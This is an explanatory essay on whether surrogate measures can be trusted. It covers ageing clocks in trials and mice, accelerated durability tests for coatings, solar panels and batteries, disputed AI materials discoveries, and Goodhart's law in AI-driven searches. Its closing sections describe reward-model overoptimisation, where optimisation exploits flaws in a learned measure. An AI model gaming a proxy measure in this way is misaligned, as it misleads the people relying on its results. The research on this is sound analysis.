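CALERIE avoided the before-and-after problem because it was randomised. It assigned 220 healthy adults, with an average age of 38, either to cut their calories by 25% for two years or to eat as usual. The dieters cut theirs by about 12%. Waziry and colleagues later measured methylation in stored blood from 197 of the participants.

DunedinPACE slowed by 2–3% in the diet group compared with the control group, with a difference at both one and two years. People who cut their intake by more than 10% had a larger response than those who cut it by less. PhenoAge and GrimAge showed no effect at either point.

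Other measurements from the same trial gave an even wider range of results. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* reports that a score based on ordinary clinical tests rose by 0.11 years per year on the diet and 0.71 in the control group. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans* found that the diet shifted methylation towards an older pattern at sites linked to calendar age. Telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes that tend to shorten with age, showed no overall difference over the two years, according to the review *Nutritional Strategies for Selected MASLD Outcomes*. Someone who chose the measurement after seeing the results could report that eating less slowed ageing, sped it up or made no difference.

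DunedinPACE might be the right clock to believe, because it measures the current pace of ageing, while PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate risk built up over a lifetime, which two years of dieting may hardly change. But its training data also included blood tests that respond directly to diet, so its change may reflect weight loss and better metabolism. Changes in DunedinPACE accounted for only small fractions of the improvements in the dieters' clinical measurements.

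Waziry and colleagues estimate from observational studies that a 2–3% slower pace of ageing corresponds to a risk of death as much as 10–15% lower. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate assumes that people whose pace slows on a diet get the same reduction in risk as people who naturally age slowly. The trial couldn't test this because it stopped following participants when the diet ended. Researchers are now checking on them 10 to 15 years later, according to *A Mechanism‐Based Framework for Anti‐Aging Strategies*. Most will be in their fifties, so few will have died.

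### Indicators from long-lived mice

Researchers already know how to make mice live longer, which allows a test that isn't yet possible in people. Austad and colleagues used this to propose 12 "aging rate indicators" in September 2026. They compare an ordinary ageing biomarker to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone. An aging rate indicator is meant to work like a speedometer, so a single reading would show whether a mouse is ageing slowly.

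The indicators came from ten kinds of slow-ageing mice: five with single-gene mutations, four on different drugs and one on a restricted diet. In most of these, fat tissue made more of a protein that burns fuel for heat and contained fewer inflammatory immune cells. Muscle and liver made more of certain proteins linked to the benefits of exercise, and the brain made more of two proteins that protect or help renew nerve cells. mTORC1, which triggers cell growth, was less active. One exception was rapamycin, which extended life more than any other single drug in the official US mouse-testing programme but didn't raise the fuel-burning protein in white fat.

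Researchers can test a marker of ageing by assigning a treatment already known to lengthen life and checking whether the marker responds. This is a better test than a correlation with age or death, which can't separate the causes of ageing from harmless signs such as grey fur. If the marker responds to a mutation, a diet and several unrelated drugs that all lengthen life, a side effect of one drug can't explain the response.

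The test can also show that a clock is weak. *LivAge* describes a clock based on gene activity in mice. The clock's reading did not change after two months of calorie restriction, and its fall after eight months could have been due to chance.

A lifespan study in mice takes three to four years and costs $100,000–300,000, but researchers measured most of the indicators after eight months of treatment, in groups of 10 to 20 mice of each sex. Austad and colleagues estimate that screening with the indicators would be about four times as fast and cost a twentieth as much. However, most of the results come from one laboratory and one stock of mice.

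A marker also has to stay the same when a treatment doesn't work. Otherwise it may only show that a mouse has been eating a drug for months. Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity interventions converge on ergothioneine*, came close to testing this. They measured hundreds of small molecules in seven tissues, trained a model on four life-extending interventions and tested whether it could distinguish mice on a fifth from untreated mice. In males it succeeded in 33 of 35 comparisons.

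All five interventions extend life in males, so the male results can't show whether the models detect interventions that fail. In females, canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol don't extend life. The models distinguished females on these two drugs from untreated females in 9 of 14 comparisons, but did so in only 4 of 21 for the three interventions that do extend life. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore about (4 ÷ 21) ÷ (9 ÷ 14), or 0.3, so a positive result would have been evidence against a drug extending life in females.

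Badenoch and colleagues point out that the comparisons overlap and that three working interventions may be too few for a model to learn from. They also suggest that the two drugs might improve metabolism in females but do harm in some other way. They are now comparing the life-extending drugs with drugs known to have no effect on lifespan.

No drug is known to slow ageing in people, but TranslAGE includes some interventions that almost certainly help. Giving up smoking lengthens life, and weight-loss surgery probably does for people with severe obesity. Among the more reliable clocks trained to predict death or the pace of ageing, only one fell significantly after people stopped smoking, and none did after gastric bypass. DunedinPACE fell after sessions of breathing oxygen under pressure, which nobody has shown to lengthen life. The studies may have been too small or too short, and scores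 for single organ systems did improve, for the lungs in ex-smokers and for metabolism after surgery. But checking 11 organ scores after the main clocks have failed to show a benefit makes it more likely that one will improve by chance.

### Walking speed, frailty and disease

Functional measures have an advantage over every clock because people care about them directly. Someone who can climb the stairs again has gained something, regardless of any change in their methylation.

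| Measure | When a trial might show a difference | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing clock | One to two years | Diet or lower inflammation may change the score without slowing ageing |
| Walking speed or grip strength | Months to a few years, in people who have begun to slow down | Practice or a new knee can improve it, and healthy 40-year-olds have little to gain |
| New frailty | About three years, in older people | The result depends on the definition |
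| First of several diseases, or death | About five years, with 3,000 people | Preventing one disease can produce the whole effect |

Doctors usually define frailty by five signs: weight loss, exhaustion, weakness, slow walking and low activity. The Berlin study counted anyone with at least one sign as frail, which may be why frailty predicted death poorly. When Vetter and colleagues required three signs, the link between frailty and death was much stronger. A trial therefore has to fix its definition of frailty before it starts.

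DO-HEALTH, a three-year trial of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise in 2,157 older adults, shows that such outcomes can be practical. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* reports that the three treatments together reduced new cases of invasive cancer and of prefrailty, the stage before frailty. A trial of the pill in people over 70 could measure the same outcomes and use a clock only as a supplement. Few people of 40 will become frail or seriously ill within five years, so a trial at that age would have to rely mostly on clocks and ordinary clinical tests.

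### A study that could validate a clock

DO-HEALTH also measured ageing clocks in 777 participants. Omega-3 slowed several clocks, and adding vitamin D and exercise increased the effect on PhenoAge, the clock that hadn't changed in CALERIE. So one trial has found both younger clock scores and less disease. It would provide only one point on a plot of trial-level association, and the bone density plots needed 14 or 15.

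The quickest way to get more points is to test blood that is already in freezers. Herzog and colleagues describe a plan called FAST, which would measure biomarkers in stored samples from completed trials of metformin, bisphosphonates (bone drugs) and two newer classes of diabetes drug. The final outcomes are already known. A convincing version of the study could run like this:

1. Find at least 20 finished randomised trials that counted deaths, disability and new diseases, and that still have blood from the start and from about a year later. They should cover several classes of drug and include drugs that failed or did harm.
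2. Before testing any blood, publish which version of which clock the study will use, and what result would count as a failure.
3. Test each person's two samples side by side, in a laboratory that doesn't know who had the treatment.
4. For each trial, compare the treated and untreated groups on the clock and on the final outcome, then fit a line through the results as SABRE did for bone density.
5. Leave out one class of drug at a time and see whether the line still predicts its results.

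A test of an ageing clock must include drugs that failed. The drugs chosen for FAST already seem to extend healthy life, and a clock whose reading fell with every drug would look excellent if it were tested only on drugs that work.

CALERIE gives an idea of how large the trials would need to be. With 197 people, it measured the effect on DunedinPACE to within about 0.16 standard deviations either way. With 500 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.07, just small enough to detect the average drug effect of 0.09 in TranslAGE. Twenty trials of 1,000 people, with two samples per person, would need 40,000 tests, about 13 times the number of samples in TranslAGE.

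If the samples are usable, an answer would take about four years: two to find them and get permission, one for laboratory work and one for analysis. That estimate is optimistic, since qualifying bone density took 12 years.

If too little stored blood survives, researchers will need new trials. A trial on the scale of TAME would take about eight years, including five years of treatment plus time for recruitment and analysis, and would add one point to the plot. Austad and colleagues put TAME's cost at about $50 million, so 15 such trials running at once would cost about $750 million. They would need 45,000 volunteers and 15 treatments with different effects on the final outcome. Even then, a pill with a new mechanism would need a trial that measured illness and deaths.

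## Predicting how long a material will last

Engineers can heat, soak and bend a coating until it breaks to get early evidence of whether it will protect steel for thirty years. A claim about such a coating has three parts: that the material exists as described, that it has the stated property now, and that it will keep the property for decades. A laboratory can check the first two within weeks, although checks that a material exists have gone wrong in well-known cases.

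### Checking that the material exists

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million new crystal structures from its AI system GNoME. It rated about 380,000 of them as stable, meaning that each has a lower calculated energy than any mixture of other compounds of the same elements. Other laboratories have independently made 736 of the structures. According to the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful at the same time.

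On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders to make predicted compounds. The team reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. A-Lab identified each product by firing X-rays at it and using software to compare the pattern of scattered rays with those expected from different crystals.

X-ray patterns can mislead when a mixture of two known crystals looks like one new crystal. They can also mislead when the elements end up in the wrong places. For example, iron and cobalt atoms might be predicted to occupy separate, regular positions but may mix at random over the same positions in the furnace. Many chemists count the mixed version as a different material, and often somebody made it long ago.

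Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab data and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that they thought that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied with further data. Chemistry World reports that he agreed a human could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

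In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explain that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and rechecked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the count is now 36 successes from 57 attempts. The A-Lab team still counts partly disordered versions as successes, while Leeman's team does not.

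Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test. They tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, by melting the ingredients of each together. Eight attempts produced an ordered crystal that a database had listed. Other chemists had already reported three of those eight, and only three were completely new compounds. Ten attempts gave disordered versions, and 11 gave a mixture of other substances. In three of the disordered samples, X-rays couldn't show whether the predicted order was there, because some elements, such as iron and cobalt, scatter X-rays almost identically.

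All eight successes were among the 11 compounds that met three conditions: a low predicted chance of disorder, a favourable calculated energy and a structure that should remain stable as its atoms vibrate. The team found this pattern in the same 34 compounds, so it needs testing on others. The success rate also varies widely with the type of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15.

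Even if the compound is real, someone still has to measure the property. A coating may stick well to a polished test plate but badly to a bridge, so a second laboratory should test several batches on the kind of steel builders use.

### Using heat to speed up ageing

Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, including many that make plastics brittle. Engineers use a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius to calculate the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of the test represents:

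acceleration factor = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test)]

Here exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. The higher it is, the more a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction.

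Suppose a coating survives 1,000 hours at 85 °C, and the steel it protects will be at 25 °C. With the temperatures in kelvin, the difference between 1 ÷ 298.15 and 1 ÷ 358.15 is 0.000562, and dividing by Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV/K) gives 6.52. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the coating ages faster in the test by a factor of exp(0.7 × 6.52), or about 96. The test then represents about 96,000 hours at 25 °C, or 11 years.

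| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 hours at 85 °C represents at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 26 | 3 years |
| 0.6 eV | 50 | 6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 96 | 11 years |
| 0.8 eV | 184 | 21 years |
| 0.9 eV | 354 | 40 years |

The same test could therefore support a claim of three years or forty years. It would represent thirty years only if the activation energy were at least 0.85 eV.

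The temperature in use matters just as much. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, an hour at 60 °C does as much damage as 17 or 18 hours at 25 °C. If the steel spends four hours a day in strong sun at 60 °C and the rest at 25 °C, its predicted life falls from 11 years to about three.

To estimate the activation energy, engineers test samples at several temperatures and record how long each takes to reach the same amount of damage. They plot the logarithm of that time against 1 ÷ T. If one reaction causes the damage, the points form a straight line, and its slope multiplied by k is the activation energy. A coating that cracks after 1,000 hours at 85 °C, 1,920 at 75 °C and 3,820 at 65 °C has an activation energy of 0.7 eV.

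Small errors grow when engineers extend the line to 25 °C. If they had tested only at 85 °C and 65 °C, and the life they measured at 65 °C had been 20% too short, they would have estimated an activation energy of 0.58 eV and predicted a life of five years instead of 11.

### When the cause of failure changes

A larger error occurs when the heat of the test changes which reaction destroys the material, instead of only speeding up the reaction that destroys it in use. In the invented example below, a coating's reaction with oxygen has an activation energy of 1.0 eV, and its reaction with moisture has an activation energy of 0.4 eV.

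| Temperature | Time until oxygen cracks it | Time until moisture cracks it |
|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 75 °C | 2,540 hours | 7,260 hours |
| 65 °C | 6,800 hours | 10,760 hours |
| 25 °C | 77 years | 8 years |

At all three test temperatures, oxygen cracks the coating before moisture can ruin it. The results fall on a perfect straight line that predicts a life of 77 years, but moisture ruins the coating in eight. As with the surrogate paradox in medicine, good early results can accompany a bad final outcome. Moisture acts faster than oxygen only below about 58 °C, so the engineers would have to test cooler samples, which takes longer, or look for early signs of moisture damage in the hot ones.

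### Solar panels that cracked

Most solar panels have a backsheet, a layered plastic film that protects the back and insulates the electrical parts. One early backsheet, AAA, had three layers of polyamide, the family of plastics that includes nylon. It passed the industry's standard IEC 61215 tests, which include exposure to damp heat, repeated heating and cooling, and ultraviolet light.

Installers put up 11–12 gigawatts of panels with polyamide (AAA) backsheets between 2010 and 2015, according to *Minimizing crack propagation in cracked PV backsheets* (2022). At 250 watts each, that is about 45 million panels. Cracks began to appear after four years, and US researchers reported that more than 90% of AAA backsheets failed within seven. The cracks went right through the film, making the panels a safety hazard. Owners had to replace whole installations, and the backsheet's manufacturer had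 gone bankrupt.

The standard tests missed the problem because they didn't apply the right stresses together or in the right order, as *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* explains. They also used little ultraviolet light. IEC 61215 requires 15 kilowatt-hours per square metre, while a panel in eastern China receives 47–60 a year, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Report on the relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance*. The test dose therefore equals three or four months of sunlight on the front of a panel, though the back receives less.

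Another cause was inside the panel. The US standards agency NIST found that acetic acid from the soft plastic around the solar cells speeds up the breakdown of polyamide. A laboratory that tested the backsheet alone would have missed this effect.

Researchers later reproduced the cracks by combining stresses and applying them in sequence. A newer polyamide backsheet lasted longer than AAA in such a test but eventually cracked too. Kiwa PVEL's *Backsheet Durability Sequence*, a commercial test, now repeats a cycle of ultraviolet light, temperature changes and humid freezing three times. Inspectors look for tiny cracks under magnification, because panels that had visibly cracked in the field have passed the usual test for electrical leakage.

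### Early warnings about Alloy 600

At the end of the 1950s, the French researcher Henri Coriou found that Alloy 600, a nickel alloy, cracked in pure water at 350 °C. This was stress corrosion cracking, in which a metal under tension cracks in surroundings that would otherwise do it little harm. The finding was an early warning to engineers, because nuclear power plants used the alloy for the thin tubes that carry hot water from the reactor through the steam generator.

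Other tests seemed to contradict Coriou. Alloy 600 did not crack in boiling magnesium chloride, but Feron, Guerre and Martin (2020), in *Stress corrosion cracking of Ni-base alloys in pressurized water reactors*, point out that Coriou's water was more like a reactor's. American laboratories got conflicting results in their own tests, according to Pinard Legry (2016), in *The saga of Alloy 600 at the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique*. INCO, the alloy's developer, spent much of the 1960s searching unsuccessfully for an impurity that might explain Coriou's cracks. The industry kept using Alloy 600 widely until the 1980s.

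Heat treatment may explain some of the disagreement. *Review of the stress corrosion cracking of Inconel 600*, from the 1970s, describes French data in which the alloy cracked after one kind of heat treatment but not after another. Two laboratories could therefore have reported conflicting results for the same alloy and both been correct.

The same review noted that cracks had appeared in only a fraction of a percent of the tubes in service. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2020) report that a crack is thought to take most of a component's life to start, so few cracks in the early years are weak evidence that few will appear later. Plants switched to alloys with more chromium, such as Alloy 690, which have performed well so far. Feron and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these alloys are immune or just take decades longer to crack.

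### Perovskite solar cells in 2025 and 2026

Perovskites are a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper. In the laboratory, the best perovskite cells turn about 27% of sunlight into electricity, which rivals silicon. But silicon panels have lasted 25 years outdoors, and perovskites have no such record.

Researchers mostly use the ISOS test protocols, which cover dark storage, constant light, temperature cycles, light-dark cycles and outdoor exposure. ISOS makes results easier to compare but sets no pass mark. Patiño López, Rivera Botia and colleagues (2026), in *The long road to outdoor stability*, found more than 7,000 devices with ISOS stability data in a public database, but only five reports that used the outdoor protocol. A wider search found about 60 papers with any outdoor test.

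Laboratory results are improving quickly. *Hierarchical interfacial anchoring for durable perovskite solar cells* (2026) describes cells with a new treatment that kept 94% of their efficiency after 400 swings between −40 and 85 °C, while untreated cells kept 61%. In separate tests, the treated cells kept 95% after 2,000 hours of light and after 1,000 hours of heat. Combined stresses are harsher on cells than single ones. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026) describes a combined test of cells designed with AI's help, which alternated 12 hours of light at 85 °C with 12 hours of darkness at about 20 °C.

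Outdoor results vary much more.

| Place | Time outdoors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 4 years | Efficiency fell by 15% |
| Quzhou, China | 3 years | Efficiency fell by 2.8% |
| Italy | 1 year | One module fell from about 15% efficiency to 12%, and another from the same batch fell below 7% |
| Cyprus and Israel | Weeks | Layers came apart |
| Germany, in the same study as Cyprus and Israel | 2.5 years | Layers stayed together |

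Patiño López and colleagues describe the Berlin test as the longest so far. The Italian result, reported in TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules*, shows why testing one module isn't enough.

*Towards linking lab and field lifetimes of perovskite solar cells* found that indoor tests with light and heat predicted six months of outdoor ageing. The best cells in that study were projected to lose 20% of their efficiency after just over 1,000 hours at 85 °C and nearly 8,200 hours at 50 °C. The Arrhenius formula then gives an activation energy of about 0.6 eV, though two temperatures are too few to test whether the formula fits.

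The Quzhou study, by Zhang and colleagues, comes from a manufacturer. The company put 20 modules outdoors and took them down once a year to measure them. It also exposed similar modules to intense ultraviolet and violet light for 14 days at 65 °C. These modules lost 3.1% of their efficiency. The company says this represents about two years outdoors, but the outdoor modules lost less than 3.1% in three years.

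The same kind of test was much less accurate for another perovskite. In the chamber, half the dose of light cut its efficiency by 70%, yet modules kept outdoors for 27 days lost only 2%. The outdoor modules received only about a tenth as much ultraviolet light, but if damage were proportional to dose, they should still have lost about 6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each new composition needs its own calibration.

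Studies also disagree about which indoor test best matches outdoor damage. *Outdoor testing identifies factors contributing to perovskite solar cell degradation* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that damage to cells aged outdoors in Spain and Poland resembled damage from constant light. But *Seasonal outdoor testing reveals distinct degradation pathways in semitransparent perovskite solar cells* (Peleg, 2026) describes cells in which constant light and outdoor ageing caused different kinds of damage. The cells had different designs, so both results may be right.

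*Interpreting accelerated tests on perovskite modules* (2024) calculated that common tests have low acceleration factors for one important kind of damage, so 1,000 hours in the laboratory may represent little time outdoors. *Perovskite Experts at NREL, Sandia Push for Outdoor Tests To Validate Durability* (Hicks, 2025) reports that researchers at two US national laboratories want companies to put modules outdoors as early as possible, find out why they fail, and then design tests that cause the same failure sooner. Their test centre, PACT, had received more than 1,000 perovskite modules by July 2026.

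### Predicting battery life from the first cycles

Researchers can often predict a battery's lifetime without extra heat by looking for small changes in its first few charges. Cycle life, the number of times a battery can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to a set level (usually 80% of the original), can take years to measure. But the voltage and current during early cycles show traces of the damage that will later end the battery's life, and a model trained on data from old batteries can learn to recognise them.

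Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 much larger, flat cells from industry. The model used the first 50 cycles to estimate physical properties, such as how easily lithium moves through each electrode, and predicted lifetime from them. The team ran these early cycles on only about half the cells and predicted the lifetimes of the rest from how they would be charged and used. The average error was 7.2%, and the team estimates the work would take 33 days instead of 1,333.

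This was a demanding test because most of the large cells lost capacity at an increasing rate, while most of the small ones lost it at a steady or slowing rate. But all the cells were lithium-ion, and the team set the end of life at 90% of the original capacity, so the model didn't have to predict what happened between 90% and 80%.

A steady decline can suddenly become steep, at a point engineers call the knee. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (Pregowska and Marynowicz, 2026) reports a correlation of up to 0.84 between measures of the knee and the end of life. It also reports that predictions become informative within 5–20 cycles.

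Battery life is harder to predict for a new chemistry. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) describes a model trained on 13 lithium-ion datasets, whose average error was about 15% on test batteries from those datasets. The model made large errors when the researchers applied it directly to sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial lithium-ion batteries. After they retrained it on some batteries of each type, its errors were 19–42% smaller than those of the best competing model. But the batteries used for retraining first had to be run to the end of their lives, so the first batteries of an AI-invented chemistry will still need full-length tests.

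Rapid cycling also misses damage that depends on time. A laboratory can complete a thousand cycles in months, but a car battery spends most of its life parked and ages even when it isn't being used.

### A sound durability check

For the thirty-year coating, a reviewer could ask for these steps:

1. Define failure in advance, such as rust on 1% of the surface, and record the heat, sunlight, salt and moisture the coating will meet.
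2. Confirm what the material is and what it does, using several batches and a second laboratory. Store some samples in the cold and dark for later comparison.
3. List the ways the coating could fail, and test it on real steel with the primer, welds and bolts that builders will use.
4. Run tests at three or more temperatures, with the lowest as close to normal use as time allows. Run others that combine heat, light, water and load.
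5. Put two older coatings through the same tests, one that lasted outdoors and one that failed early. A test that can't tell them apart is no use for judging a new one.
6. Continue until samples fail, then cut them open. If the hottest samples failed in a different way, leave them out of the Arrhenius line.
7. Publish a forecast of the damage expected after one, two, four and eight years, with a range for each.
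8. Place coated panels in real service at several sites, and examine them on that schedule.

The last step should start as soon as the first good batch exists, because a delay can't be made up later. Each site needs enough panels to reveal an uncommon fault. If one panel in ten will crack by year four, inspectors need 22 panels to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one crack. They can look at every panel on each visit but cut up only a few, so that enough remain for later years.

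The early inspections test the forecast as well as the coating. If the damage after two years is twice what the engineers predicted, they can correct the acceleration factor with 28 years of the claimed 30-year lifetime left, and builders who first used the coating on structures that are easy to repaint will have little to repair.

Nuclear plants have used a version of this for decades. Many operators keep samples of the reactor vessel's steel inside the vessel, closer to the fuel than the wall is, and remove them on a schedule. The samples receive more radiation than the wall, so they show damage before the wall does. Engineers could test the coating similarly by putting some panels on a hot, salty coast, provided they fail there in the same way as panels on an ordinary bridge.

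## When the AI searched for whatever moved the measurement

Bone density works as a surrogate for fracture risk with most osteoporosis drugs that people have developed. But if an AI screened thousands of chemicals only for their effect on density, sodium fluoride would rank near the top, even though it makes bone more brittle as well as denser. Other chemicals with the same fault, which no chemist would have picked, might rank there too. A surrogate that works well for the treatments people chose can therefore still be misleading about the winner of a large search.

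### Luck in the winning score

Suppose an AI tests 1,000 pills for their effect on an ageing clock, with higher scores meaning more improvement. The average pill does nothing, and the true effects and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the highest score should be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

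That pill probably came first partly because it works and partly because its measurement error was lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that separates the two. If the errors average zero, it is:

expected true effect = average + (measured effect − average) × V_true ÷ (V_true + V_error)

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1, so the expected true effect is half the measured one, or about 2.3. Suppose the pills' effects on the final outcome also have a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with their true effects on the clock. The winner's expected benefit is then 0.5 × 2.3, or about 1.15, a quarter of its measured score. The winner also has roughly an 11% chance of making the final outcome worse.

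| Pills tested | Best measured score | Its average true effect on the clock | Its average effect on the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.72 |

A larger search finds a better pill on average, but it also overstates the pill's effect by more. Chemists have seen the benefit in docking, where software scores how well a molecule fits a protein. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared searches of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules against the same bacterial enzyme. Twice the share of tested molecules from the larger search worked, and the ones that worked were more potent.

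The table assumes that effects and errors follow normal distributions, that the errors are independent of everything else, and that one straight line links the clock to the final outcome, even for extreme scores. The last assumption is the least safe, because the search selects for extreme scores.

### When the search finds a flaw

A search can also find candidates that change the measurement without changing the process behind it. Repeating the measurement won't expose them, because they do change it.

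For example, when chemists docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, a protein, the software had used the wrong chemical form for more than 98% of the 100 top-ranked molecules. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000. If one molecule in 100,000 has a flaw like this, a library of a million contains only ten of them, but a library of a billion contains 10,000, more than enough to fill the top 100.

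An AI that designs molecules can find the flaws in a measurement with far fewer tries. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a model that matched the best docking scores of several other methods with 10,000 evaluations instead of 400,000. But its top molecules included greasy ones that a chemist would consider unreasonable as drugs.

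Medical tests have similar weaknesses. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, also depends on how long red blood cells live, because sugar builds up on them over time. The antibiotic dapsone can shorten the cells' lives, which lowers HbA1c even if blood sugar stays the same.

Ageing clocks are sensitive to the mix of cells in a blood sample. Naive T cells are immune cells that haven't yet met their target, and effector T cells have become active. *Functional genomics analysis identifies T and NK cell activation as a driver* tested four clocks on sorted cells and found that they gave effector CD8 T cells ages 19 to 42 years higher than naive ones from the same donor. If the gap is 30 years and a drug replaces effector cells with naive cells in a tenth of the sample, the clock's estimate would fall by about three years without any cell becoming younger.

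Switching to another epigenetic clock may not help. In *Variations in Innate Immune Cell Subtypes Correlate with Epigenetic Clocks*, people with more naive T cells had lower scores on both GrimAge2 and DunedinPACE. Zhang, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering the role of immune cell composition in epigenetic age acceleration*, note that only some clocks even partly account for the mix of immune cells. A shift towards naive T cells might still be useful, since people need them to fight new infections and have fewer of them as they age. A reviewer would have to find out whether the body had made more naive T cells or the drug had merely moved other cells out of the blood.

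### Four kinds of failure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four types. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other three examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Type | What goes wrong | Everyday example | The anti-inflammatory pill |
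|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A coach picks basketball players by height alone | A measured effect of 4.6 is really about 2.3 |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | A wind gauge misreads winds above its design limit | Inflammation falls so far that patients can't fight infections |
| Causal | An action changes the measure but not the goal | A teacher alters students' grades | The pill changes the mix of cells in the blood |
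| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | A company designs its pill around the regulator's favourite clock |

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the regressional type is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the easiest type to correct, because a reviewer can estimate how much of a score is luck. *Embedded Agency* points out that the extremal type is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. The causal type doesn't require intent to cheat. If changing the cell mix is easier than slowing ageing, a search that ranks pills by clock score will tend to find pills that change the cell mix.

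### Pushing a learned measure too far

Researchers can't run thousands of long drug trials to find where a surrogate stops predicting the real outcome, but they can run a similar experiment on language models. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its choices. They generated many answers to each question, kept the one a small model scored highest, and scored it with the large model.

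As they generated more answers, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, even though the small model's score kept rising. The large model's score fitted this formula:

score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of answers, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. If the score peaked at 100 answers, for example, the formula would give 56% of the peak gain at 60,000 answers and no gain at about five million.

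Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary lucky errors can't explain the fall, because under the shrinkage formula a higher measured score always means a higher true score on average. Training the small models on more comparisons improved the results and reduced the over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) used a model small enough to calculate exactly. When the measure overrated a few rare, bad outputs, true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as the search intensified. When it overrated a common output, quality fell from the start. A small search can therefore expose a flaw in the measure that affects common outputs, but may look like a success if the flaw affects only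 rare ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that training data can limit the possible gain, which grows roughly with the square root of either the search effort or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The rule comes from chatbot answers and may not hold for drugs, but hardly any trials link a treatment's effect on an ageing clock to its effect on health.

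### ClockBase Agent

In *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles*, Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches old experiments for anything that lowers the reading on an ageing clock. They applied more than 40 clocks to about two million human and mouse samples from public archives. Most of the original researchers were studying something else, such as a disease or a gene, and never checked whether their treatments affected ageing.

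The system, ClockBase Agent, has three AI agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One identifies the treated and untreated groups in each study, then writes and runs code to compare them. Another interprets the result using published research on ageing, and the third scores how promising the treatment looks.

The main search covered more than 43,500 comparisons from 13,211 studies of gene activity in mice. In 5,756 of them, the treatment, gene change or disease had a statistically significant effect on the clock. Most made the mice look older, but more than 500 interventions made them look younger. The team set its threshold so that about 5% of the significant results, or fewer than 300, should be flukes. The threshold doesn't correct the size of the effects, and some groups had only three samples, so the largest effects are probably overstated.

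Some of the results may also reflect changes in the mix of cells. One of the largest falls in clock age came from removing IRF4, a gene that immune cells need to mature. Removing it could change which cells are in a sample without slowing ageing.

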